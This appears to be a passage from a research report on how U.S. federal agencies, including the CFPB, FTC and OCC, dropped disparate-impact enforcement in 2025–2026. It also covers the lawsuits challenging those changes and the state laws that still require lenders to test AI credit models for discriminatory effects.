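The monitor and Upstart were arguing over what a court might require. Federal agencies have since largely stopped asking that question. In January 2025, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had told some credit card lenders to search for less discriminatory models. That April, as NCLC recounts, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

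The CFPB's rule removing the effects test from its lending regulation took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice to Congress from the GAO, its audit office. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB's rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit on better terms to disadvantaged groups. Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a similar programme that would have offered some applicants lower rates based on their neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to take part.

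Other agencies have moved in the same direction. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to adopt a policy against disparate-impact claims and agreed to modify settlements with car dealers. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* adds that the commission will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. The OCC removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

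The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court on October 29, 2026, to challenge the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

States can still enforce their own laws. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, lists California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York among the states that have written disparate impact into law. Massachusetts settled with a student lender that had allegedly failed to test its AI models for discriminatory effects. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the models also used default rates at applicants' colleges,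 which allegedly disadvantaged some racial groups.

A lender's reason to search for a fairer model therefore now depends more on where its customers live. Comparing lenders' searches before and after July 2026, in states with and without their own rules, could show how much of this work depended on legal pressure. Upstart's public reports cannot be used for this comparison because the monitorship ended in March 2024.
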